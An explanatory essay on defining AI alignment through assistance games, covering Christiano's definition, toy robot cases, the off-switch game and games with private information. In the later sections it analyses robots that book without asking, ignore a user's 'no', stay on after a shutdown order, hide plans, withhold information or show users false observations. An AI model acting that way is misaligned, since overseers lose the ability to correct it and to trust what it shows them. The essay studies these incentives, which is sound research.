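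Christiano's definition gives up precision, and he himself called it "extremely imprecise". He saw problems with both "trying" and "what H wants", and thought the second was even harder to pin down. He also warned against assuming that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to say that humans are after that.

### Motivation and competence

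Shah explained that Christiano's definition is appealing because it divides the work into motivation and competence. Researchers first get a system that is trying to help, then make it good at helping. They had mostly divided the work into definition and optimisation before, writing down the behaviour or objective they wanted and then building something to achieve it.

Shah preferred the split into motivation and competence, partly because he could imagine a person who sincerely tried to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals. He also expected its failures to be less severe, since a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong objective may do something terrible, whereas a slightly incompetent helper will usually cause small problems. He admitted that the split is informal and that researchers had done little work with it when he wrote. Many researchers would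 also expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave as if it maximised expected value, which would bring back the problems of a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong objective.

The assistance game doesn't fit neatly into either way of dividing the work. Like the first, it has an objective and an optimiser, but the objective is to serve a person whose wishes the robot doesn't know. Shah thought that splitting the work into definition and optimisation leaves little room for interaction between system and user. That objection is fair for a fixed reward function, but much weaker for a game in which the robot learns by interacting with the person.

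Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised the main difficulty for the motivational view. Suppose an AI infers what its user wants with a hand-written algorithm that generally works well but fails to infer that the user objects to "mindcrime", meaning harm to conscious beings that exist only in a computer simulation. Dai asked whether that AI was still trying to do what the user wanted. He argued that errors about a user's values can be of any size and that some must be grave enough that the AI is no longer "trying", but he could not see where Christiano would draw the line.

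Christiano replied that the AI in Dai's example was aligned and had made a moral error. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone but is still too weak to do it, and that hides its plan because it knows its user would object. We can use this reply to test alignment by checking whether the system knows that the user doesn't want what it is doing. The test works well for plotters, but it counts any system as aligned if its beliefs are wrong enough. Another researcher raised this objection using inverse reinforcement learning. If a robot's assumptions about human behaviour are so poor that it infers a completely wrong reward function, it is hard to say how being wrong about the user's wishes differs from pursuing something unrelated to them.

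Dai also worried that helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, could look like details for later because the split puts both under "competence". Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters, but he still thought motivation was the most urgent part.

The motivational view is also hard to apply to systems made of several parts. In one example from the discussion, an AI that imitates a well-meaning human uses a far more intelligent question-answering machine, and destroys the world by asking it careless questions. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor expected the result. When asked about the whole system, he said it had no single motivation, but that if he had to choose, he would say it failed on motivation.

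### Four cases

Four small cases show where the definitions differ. In each, the robot's users behave in an ordinary way, which in the paperclip cases means making their favourite item.

The *honest mistake* is the case of the fruit buyer with good information, which buys apples for someone who wanted oranges. It knows that nine in ten people who send it for fruit without saying which kind want apples. Asking everyone would have earned less on average, so buying apples was the best response to the people it serves and the optimum by its own beliefs. It also fits the team optimum if speaking up reduces the user's reward by no more than a question would. In the best pair of policies, people who want oranges say so and the robot takes silence to mean apples, as it did here. Had the robot been 90% sure when the true figure was 60%, buying would have earned 6.8 on average and asking 9, so buying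 would have been optimal only by its own beliefs.

The robot with *absurd beliefs* believes that people make samples of whatever they like least. When a user makes two staples, it concludes that she wants paperclips and makes 90 of them. It expects the two of them to earn 68, but they earn 24, less than half of what they would earn if the robot ignored her. The robot is still optimal by its own beliefs, and a robot with a sign error in its idea of the reward would be too.

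The *lookup table* has three lines: if the user makes two staples, make 90 staples; if the user makes one of each, make 50 of each; if the user makes two paperclips, make 90 paperclips. It has no beliefs or aims. Filling in the lines at random would produce this table once in 27 attempts on average. It is the robot's half of the team optimum, and also a best response to users who make their favourite item.

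The *slightly clumsy* assistant understands its users and wants to help them, but one time in a hundred it fumbles the controls and makes 50 of each item when it meant to make 90 of the right one. Each fumble lowers its score by 17.5 on average, which brings its overall average from 69 down to about 68.8, so it fails all three candidates. It fails even by its own beliefs, since it would agree that the fumble was a mistake.

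| Case | Half of the team optimum | Best response to the actual user | Optimum by the robot's own beliefs | Christiano's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Passes | Passes | Passes | Aligned |
| Absurd beliefs | Fails | Fails | Passes | Aligned if read literally, which Dai's objection disputes |
| Lookup table | Passes | Passes | No verdict, as it has no beliefs | Not aligned, as it isn't trying to do anything |
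| Slightly clumsy | Fails | Fails | Fails | Aligned |

The absurd robot seems to be the strongest evidence against defining alignment solely as optimal play by the robot's own beliefs. A buyer who learned that a robot reliably does the opposite of what people show it would not be reassured to hear that its actions were optimal given its beliefs. The clumsy assistant, like the one that drops the coffee cup, is evidence against all three candidate definitions. The definitions based on half of the team optimum and on best response agree in every row only because these users are so cooperative. With the users who make one of each out of habit, the same lookup table would still be half of the team optimum but would no longer be a best response.

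### Behaviour without motive

A definition based on policies concerns only behaviour, so the lookup table passes. This is not obviously a mistake. If the game included everything the robot could ever meet, a table that played it optimally would do exactly what a devoted assistant would do, and a user would have little reason to mind that it lacked devotion.

Real tests cover much less than that. Suppose the office starts to need drawing pins. The table has no line for them, but an assistant trying to help would try to find out how many were needed. Motive matters largely because it predicts what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. A robot that played well to win its owner's trust, planning to use that trust for something else, would have the same record as the devoted assistant until the game ended.

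Expected reward also ignores what the robot would do in situations that never arise, such as how it would respond to a user making one of each when users always make their favourite. Game theorists often address this by requiring a good choice after every possible history, including those that should never occur. This requirement is reasonable for an assistant, but someone must then specify what the robot should believe after seeing something it thought impossible.

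A robot's behaviour can also fail to reveal its motives. A saboteur that understands users perfectly and wants them to be as badly off as possible would respond to every user who makes her favourite just as the robot with absurd beliefs does. When a user makes two staples, for example, the saboteur makes 90 paperclips because it knows they are the worst thing it could give her. Carroll notes a similar problem in learning from people, in which wrong combinations of a person's goals and way of planning can always explain the person's behaviour perfectly. For Christiano, the robot with absurd beliefs is aligned and the saboteur is about as misaligned as a robot can be, but the two are equally bad when judged against the best response to the actual user.

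Someone might be able to tell a helper with absurd beliefs from a saboteur by talking to them, because the helper should change course once it learns the truth about its users, which the saboteur already knows. But this only works if the helper's beliefs let it treat a correction as evidence of the truth. A robot that expects people to say the opposite of what they mean will take "please make staples" as further proof that its user wants paperclips.

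### Optimality as a matter of degree

Attempts to define goal-directed behaviour run into a case like the clumsy assistant. The Go program AlphaGo lost to its successor AlphaZero, so it did not play optimally, but it would be strange to deny that its play was aimed at winning. One proposed fix is to count a policy as goal-directed if a learning algorithm with limited resources could have reached it while training for the goal. For assistants, the obvious fix is to score them without setting a threshold they must reach, for example by measuring how much reward they lose by playing suboptimally.

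With users who make their favourite, the best response earns 69, the clumsy assistant 68.8, the robot that ignores everyone 51.5 and the robot with absurd beliefs 24. That ranking seems right, so defining optimal play as the best response to the actual user avoids its worst result with these users. Changing the users doesn't fix the definition based on the robot's own beliefs, under which the absurd robot still gets a perfect score and the clumsy one a lower score.

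Christiano thought that anyone who talks about aligned AI must have some such milder definition in mind, because nobody will build an AI that knows every relevant fact and so never makes a morally important mistake. He added that no one had yet offered a convincing milder definition, and that there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

Dai had suggested calling an AI "X% aligned" if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that an AI can lose value for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as an accident in a physics experiment. He also thought that unlimited computing power would remove difficulties that matter a great deal in practice, including those caused by an AI's imperfect model of people. This second point seems right when the model is crude because the robot has too little computing power.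 But if the designers built a false assumption into the model, more computing power would only make the robot follow that assumption more exactly.

The assistance game avoids part of the first problem because it measures a robot against the best policy available with that robot's actions and information, not against the best imaginable future. But the score still combines losses from clumsiness, ignorance and ill will in one number. Because the score is an average, it can also hide rare disasters. The clumsy assistant loses 0.175 per game on average. A robot that plays perfectly except for causing a loss of 175,000 once in a million games has the same average loss, but few people would be indifferent between the two.

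### A statement of the problem or a solution

A common complaint about assistance games is that they describe what we want from an AI without bringing us closer to getting it. Shah compared them with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Shah called that idea English poetry and assistance games "math poetry about what we want". Neither explains how to build a friendly AI. He wrote that this requires knowing where the AI's abilities come from, and if they come from training a large network, nobody writes the program that does the thinking. He believed that a robot with exactly the right human model and range of possible rewards would behave well in many of the ways people hope for, but nobody knows how to provide either.

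Christiano similarly suggested that Yudkowsky and other critics of the game might do best to call it a "problem restatement" that might help explain the problem to AI researchers without talk of killer robots. People should then compare it with other statements of the problem, not with proposed solutions. He wasn't sure that the critics actually held this view.

A researcher who had been defending the wider approach accepted the description but didn't see it as a defeat. When talking to other AI researchers, he had found it very useful to point to one precise mathematical object, whereas words like "alignment" were associated with a cluster of blog posts. Shah also valued the original paper mainly for its formalism, and saw its results about teaching as examples of how the formalism can be used.

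Carroll's survey puts the game to the kind of use they had in mind, redescribing other methods as special cases of it. In learning from human preferences, the robot repeatedly asks the person which of two behaviours they prefer. In imitation learning, the person demonstrates what the robot should do, and the robot copies it, assuming that copying will earn a high reward. These descriptions show how the methods differ in their assumptions about the person, which Carroll thought caused most of their problems. Some of the descriptions are loose, however. Carroll even includes debate, where AIs argue with each other and a human picks the winner. If nearly every method can be described as a case of the game, the framework gives little reason to prefer one of them.

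The objection that the game solves nothing is a good reason not to call it a safety technique, but a poor reason to reject it as a definition. The definition of a prime number doesn't have to provide a way to factor numbers. The more serious worry, which the same defender shared, is that the game moves all the difficulty into the prior and the human model, and may have replaced a hard problem with an impossible one. The game can still serve as a definition, because a definition can refer to facts that nobody knows. The best response to the actual user is a definite policy, or set of equally good ones, whether or not anyone has measured *h* and *D*. But checking a particular assistant against it requires estimating both, and a bad enough estimate would lead the checker to reject the fruit buyer and accept the robot that makes paperclips for people who want staples.

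## When optimal play defers to the user

A robot that plays an assistance game well will often ask the user what she wants, wait, or accept being switched off, because doing so earns more of the reward it shares with her. How often it defers depends on how sure it is of what she wants and how far it trusts her answers. Most people would expect an aligned assistant to defer in these ways, and much of the appeal of defining alignment as optimal play is that designers may not need explicit rules to make it do so.

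### Asking, waiting and watching

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), with Rohin Shah as first author, describes three behaviours of this kind. Shah explained them in a TalkRL podcast interview, *DeepMind Research Scientist Dr. Rohin Shah on Value Alignment*. The paper compares assistance with reward learning, in which one part of a system infers what the person wants and a separate part acts on the result. An optimal robot in an assistance game does both together, so its plans can take account of what it expects to learn later.

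In Shah's first example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. This plan keeps all three pies possible until the robot knows which one Alice wants. A system that completes its learning before it acts can't form this plan, because the part that bakes can't ask questions.

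The second behaviour is asking only questions that matter. A household robot whose sole aim was to learn its owner's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would like to hide if Martians landed, because every answer would give it information about θ. An optimal assistant asks about dinner but postpones the question about Martians until there is some sign of them, because until then the answer wouldn't affect anything it is likely to do.

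The third is learning from the user while helping her. A robot loading the dishwasher sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could also watch her bake, but it would only start helping the next time she baked.

Shah told TalkRL that the paper is about agents that are optimal by definition, and whether people want such agents. But there is some evidence that trained systems can learn the same behaviors. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Woodward and colleagues found that neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to seek information and to answer each other's questions.

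Language models can also decide whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that lists a few things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the improvement is greater than the penalty for asking, the same calculation the fruit buyer made about apples and oranges.

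On a household planning task, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. In another task, where users could easily correct an answer after seeing it, the assistant often concluded that asking first would add nothing. The users were themselves language models, so the effort they spent and the corrections they made were simpler than those of real people. But the assistant had to rely on its own model of the user, which differed from the simulated user.

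### The off-switch game

People can correct a badly phrased answer afterwards, but they may need to stop a machine before it takes an action that cannot be undone. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death.

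Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the problem as a small assistance game. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the user. She knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the user. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

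| Robot's choice | User presses the off switch | User lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the user allows an action worth *U*. Theorem 1 concerns a rational user, who allows the action if *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. With such a user, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks *U* might be positive but might also be negative.

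To see why, first compare waiting with acting at once. If the action is good, the user allows it and waiting has cost nothing. If it is harmful, she stops it, and waiting has prevented the harm. Now compare waiting with switching off. If the action is harmful, the result is the same either way, and if it is good, waiting secures the benefit. Write *G* for the gain the robot expects from the action, counting harmful cases as zero, and *L* for the loss it expects, counting good cases as zero. Waiting then beats acting by *L* and beats switching off by *G*, so its advantage over the better of the two is whichever is smaller:

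$$\Delta = \min(G, L)$$

Neither can be negative, and if both good and harmful outcomes are possible, both are positive.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking.

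Rob gains from asking because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If she approved six proposals in ten by rolling dice, deferring would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob should book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot has good reason to protect itself against. It has no such reason when a person switches it off only if it is about to do harm. They contrast this with an earlier approach by Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

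The theorem holds even when the robot is confident. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking is now worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but asking gains only half a point.

Rob may be uncertain about the facts of a situation rather than Alice's tastes. He could know exactly what she likes in a hotel and still not know that her former husband runs this one. An off switch can therefore be useful to a robot even if it knows its user's reward function perfectly, provided she knows something it doesn't. Her decision is a less reliable guide when she lacks information the robot has.

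### Confident robots and unreliable users

If Rob is certain what the hotel is worth, it learns nothing from Alice's decision. If Alice is also rational, deferring has the same value as taking the better action immediately, so Δ is zero. But if Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and there is a 1% chance that Alice will turn it down by mistake, deferring is worth 9.9 and booking is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is certain what an action is worth, deferring is optimal only if the user never makes a mistake. A machine with a fixed objective is in the same position.

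Real users make mistakes, though usually not at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a *noisily rational* user, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her decisions approach coin tosses. With β = 10, she wrongly rejects a hotel worth 10 to her about 27% of the time, but almost never rejects one worth 60. If Alice decides like this, deferring in the first hotel case is worth about 16.5, still far more than the 10 Rob gets by booking. In the second case it is worth about 39.5, and booking is worth 40. An optimal Rob therefore asks her about one hotel and books the other without asking, although she is equally reliable about both.

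If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive has a simple form:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

*C* is the event that the user overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the expected utility that these overrides would lose if they were independent of *U*. The first term is the expected utility gained because they depend on *U*. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, and with how much more likely the user is to allow an action when the action is better. If μ is zero, acting and switching off have the same expected utility, so the second term is zero and waiting is optimal however noisy the user's choices are.

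Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would be unlikely to understand a problem with its driving, so the optimal policy is not to defer, which agrees with common sense.

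Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and noisy rationality. They treat a user who makes mistakes as a rational player who, with some probability, has the exact opposite of the user's real preferences. Let *v* be the probability that she wrongly stops a good action, and *w* the probability that she wrongly allows a harmful one. Deferring is then worth

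$$G(1 - v) - L\,w$$

Acting at once is better than deferring if $Gv > L(1 - w)$, that is, if the gains the user would wrongly block exceed the losses she would rightly prevent. The car easily satisfies this condition because it expects little harm from its own driving and the toddler would block many good journeys.

Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if harmful, and the user's reliability in each case. This holds only if the size of the stakes doesn't affect how often the user errs. Suppose that good actions are worth either 1 or 99, equally often, and that the user wrongly stops half of them. If she stops only those worth 1, deferring yields an average of 49.5 when the action is good. If her mistakes are unrelated to the stakes, it yields 25, even though the five numbers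 are the same. The stakes do affect how often a noisily rational user errs, so in that case the robot has to use the original formula for Δ.

Making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants can make it more deferential but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a robot that receives a noisy indication of what a customer wants. Its average value to customers was highest when its uncertainty matched the result of Bayesian updating, and fell as its uncertainty rose above that level. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that gives good evidence too little weight is bad at choosing which action to propose, and the user can only stop a poor proposal, not improve it.

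### More than one decision

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that switches off gives up nothing else. Most assistants would have more work to do. Suppose Rob has a second hotel to offer, also worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, and is free to ignore an order to switch off. Alice hears about the first hotel and orders Rob to switch off. Rob learns only that she would rather have nothing than the first hotel. Staying on and proposing the second has an expected value of 18, while switching off is worth 0, so an optimal Rob drops the first hotel but stays on.

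Giving Alice a third reply, "not that one", fixes this problem. She will use it if she might want another hotel, so an order to switch off means that nothing else Rob could offer is worth having, and Rob has no reason to stay on. But the fix relies on Alice choosing the right reply and on Rob trusting her to do so. As Rob's plans grow longer, Alice will find them harder to judge, so she will make more mistakes and an optimal robot will have more reason to overrule her.

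Alice could ask Rob to break its plans into small steps that are easy to judge and get her approval for each, but answering the questions would take up her time. Theorem 1 assumes that answering questions doesn't burden her. In the second hotel case, asking is worth only half a point, so if answering would bother Alice by more than that, an optimal Rob books without giving her a chance to object. People would probably want a household robot to skip such questions, since one that asked permission before picking up each mug would be very annoying.

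In these examples the robot never does what the user has just forbidden. It stays on to suggest something else, or it skips a question that seemed hardly worth asking. This disobedience is fairly mild, and it might avert an immediate disaster. But it does little to help a user who wants the robot off because something is wrong with the robot itself, rather than with the hotel it suggested.

### Listening without obeying

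Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to an older result about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose a decision-maker can get a free piece of information *E* before choosing an action *f*. Then

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The left side is the average result of choosing the best action after hearing each possible answer, and the right side is the result of choosing now. Free information can't lower the decision-maker's expected result, because the decision-maker can always ignore it.

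Deferring has no such guarantee, Neth points out, because a robot that defers must do what the user says. Suppose that, whatever Alice really wants, there is a probability ε that her answer misleads Rob. In the second hotel case, deferring is then worth

$$40.5(1 - \varepsilon) - 0.5\,\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

compared with 40 for booking at once. Rob stops deferring when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. A bad phone line could easily cause that many errors. Alice might also lie, or be mistaken about what she wants, which a better phone line wouldn't help with.

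At an error rate of 2%, an optimal Rob is willing to hear Alice's answer but doesn't always obey it. If she says no, Rob concludes that there is an 84% chance she doesn't want the hotel. But a hotel she dislikes is worth −5 to her on average, while a hotel she likes is worth 45. Booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, so Rob books it. Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem while doing this. Rob would avoid asking Alice if her "no" automatically cancelled the booking, but if her "no" were only a message, Rob could ask her and then ignore the answer.

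Some agents would even refuse to listen to the user. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that advanced AI systems would be certain of this, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. Suppose Alice always answers truthfully, but Rob has a 2% chance of drawing the opposite conclusion from what she says. By the same arithmetic as before, Rob expects about 39.7 if it listens and 40 if it doesn't. According to Neth, any chance of faulty updating, however small, makes refusing free information the better choice in *some* situation.

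Other decision rules can have the same effect. Some give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer to avoid evidence. Designers might have good reasons to build such agents, since many people are cautious in these ways. But the designers would lose the guarantee that the agents will always choose to learn what people prefer.

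One reply to Neth is that a robot *should* overrule a user who is probably confused. The toddler's car does this, and a parent who obeyed every order from a furious child would be a poor parent. If Alice's "no" is more likely to make her miss a hotel she would love than to save her from one she would hate, ignoring it serves her better on average. On this view, Neth has shown that optimal play doesn't always defer, but not that it is flawed.

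Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be rational, and that it looks acceptable if Rob has a reasonable prior. With a strange prior, the same reasoning can look terrible. Robots were meant to be uncertain about the reward function because nobody knows how to write down the correct one, and deference was supposed to make that unnecessary. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

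The two hotel cases show how much can depend on it. With misleading answers at rate ε, Rob's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \min(G, L) - \varepsilon(G + L)$$

In the first case *G* is 18 and *L* is 8, so Rob defers as long as Alice misleads it less than about 31% of the time. Suppose the first case describes users like Alice correctly and they mislead Rob 2% of the time, but Rob has the more optimistic prior from the second case. With the correct prior, Rob would defer and earn 17.5 on average. Instead it always books and earns 10 on average, and four in ten of its users get a hotel they would have turned down.

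Neth also worries about larger and irreversible decisions, and borrows an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. High stakes alone don't make an optimal robot act without asking. Suppose the robot believes there is a 99% chance that the plan is worth 100 to people and a 1% chance that it is worth −20,000 because they would hate the orange sky. Then *G* is 99 and *L* is 200. The robot would ask first, and would still trust an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong. But if it puts the plan's value in the bad case at −20 instead of −20,000, *L* falls to 0.2, and it will act without asking unless people's answers are at least 99.8% reliable.

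## Correct optimal play that still looks wrong

The robots that worried Neth had a strange prior or were misled by their users' answers, so a defender of optimal play can blame the prior or the answers. Optimal play is harder to defend if it still looks wrong when the robot has a correct prior and a correct model of its user. In the original off-switch game, such a robot can always wait for a rational user's decision, because it knows nothing that she doesn't. But real assistants read logs, files and web pages that their users never see. When each player sees something the other doesn't, optimal play can include bypassing the off switch and hiding information from the user.

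### An off switch with private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the robot's three options (act, switch itself off, or propose and wait), but first gives each player a private observation of the state of the world. Both players know the rules.

In their smallest example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works properly on only one of them, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

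| User's system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always waits. A user on 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she stops it. A user on 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she lets it go ahead. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Both users choose rationally, but when the code is legacy code, the user on 1.0 blocks code that would have worked, and the user on 2.0 allows code that fails.

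The robot therefore does better to run legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, than to wait, which is worth −0.5. With modern code, the user always decides correctly, so the robot waits for her decision. This plan earns 1.75 on average, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. In one game out of four, the robot runs code that a perfectly rational user would have stopped, and she is better off as a result.

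The original theorem still holds as a special case. The robot can always wait without lowering the payoff if the user knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. Between these cases, the robot may wait less often when the user learns more. In a variant with systems 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always waits if the user can read only the first digit of her version number. If she can read the whole number, the robot runs one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. This is because she can now always decide correctly about the other kind of code, but the same decisions would often be wrong for the kind the robot runs without asking.

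Keeping the assistant ignorant can also backfire. In another of their examples, a bug-fixing assistant that can tell "some" bugs from "many" asks before fixing "some". If it can't tell them apart, it fixes the bugs in either case without asking.

### More messages, less asking

In the file game, the obvious remedy is to let the robot say which code it has. One word is enough. The user then always decides correctly, the robot always waits, and the average payoff rises to 2. In general, a robot that can describe everything it sees can always defer at no cost. (It works the other way round as well: a user who describes everything she sees can leave every decision to the robot.)

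If the robot can say only a little, it may defer less than if it could say nothing. Garber and colleagues prove this with a game in which the robot sees one of three things and the user one of four. Their published payoffs leave two plans tied, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie. Here is the altered game, rescaled to whole numbers and with all twelve combinations equally likely:

| User's system | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
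|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| C | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With no messages, the best plan is to wait every time. The user allows the code only on system D, and the average payoff is 5. Running Z without asking would lower the average to 4.92.

Now let the robot attach one of two labels to its proposal. It does best by using them to tell X from Y, since confusing those two greatly lowers the payoff. That leaves no label for Z, so the robot runs Z without asking, and the average payoff is 6.58. It could still wait every time by giving Z and Y the same label, but the average would then be only 6.5. With a third label it can distinguish all three, so it goes back to always waiting and averages 6.92. If we make Z more common and adjust the payoffs to match, one extra label can turn a robot that always asks into one that almost never does.

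### Hiding things from the user

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an optimal assistant would ever restrict what the user sees. They say an action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the user a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state. Deleting half of a log counts as interference, but skipping the log to finish the job sooner does not, because writing the log would have delayed the job and so had a different effect on the world.

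Optimal play sometimes reveals more than the user would otherwise see. Suppose a robot installs software on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation fails half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, she shouldn't run it, so she gets 0. If the robot turns the log on, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, and she gets 0.5 on average. The optimal robot therefore turns the log on, even though this exposes its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where earlier work found an incentive to hide error messages.

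When the robot knows something the user doesn't, it can communicate it by hiding other information. In the main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics chips. Only the robot knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her software. It can't talk to her, but it can remove entries from the list. The optimal robot removes every incompatible version, so whatever she picks will work. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves some hiding. If she assumes the list is complete, she will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable, but the mistake does her no harm.

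Another of the paper's cases is harder to like. A user picks one of two machines for a computing job, and later the robot has to pick one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. The right machine is worth 1 to her now and 10 later. Suppose the first two machines both use CPUs, but of different brands. If the robot shows her the truth, she picks her favourite brand, and the robot learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. If she is equally likely to prefer either type, the robot's later guess is right half the time, so she gets 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6.

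But the robot can also make one of the two look like a GPU machine. Her choice then shows which type she prefers and so secures the later 10. She gets her favourite brand only by luck, so the total is 10.5. The robot has shown her something false to find out what she wants, and she is much better off by the game's scoring.

The last incentive comes from noisy decisions. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual identifies the right setting and gives its value, while a short summary only identifies the right setting. A perfectly rational user averages 4 with either. A noisily rational user, with β = 1 in the earlier formula, averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the optimal robot withholds the manual.

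The manual's length plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that a manual is more complicated and so easier to misread. Half the time, the user learns from the manual that only 1 is at stake, and she then chooses wrongly 27% of the time. With the summary, she expects 4 to be at stake and chooses wrongly less than 2% of the time. The robot gains by keeping her from finding out that little is at stake. For users who choose almost at random, the manual is better.

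In another simulation, a noisily rational user chose among five products, and the user and the robot could each know things about a product that the other didn't. When the robot had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. When it had private information about two products and the user chose almost at random, it did best by hiding all but one, which amounts to choosing for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding products did more harm, because it wasted information that only she had.

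### Free information with two players

The user does worse with the full CUDA list than with the shortened one, even though the full list is more informative. This seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information can't lower a single decision-maker's expected result.

The answer depends on what she knows about the robot. If she knows only that some entries are missing, she learns less from the shortened list than from the full one. But if she knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which applies to the robot's whole policy and assumes that the user knows that policy. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot does not interfere in this sense.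 Roughly, if an optimal robot withholds something, it could instead reveal everything, and the user could discard the extra detail herself and act as she would have before. The pair would do just as well, for the same reason that free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it.

Similarly, Garber and colleagues show that in their game, giving either player a more informative observation never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together, even when it makes the robot wait less.

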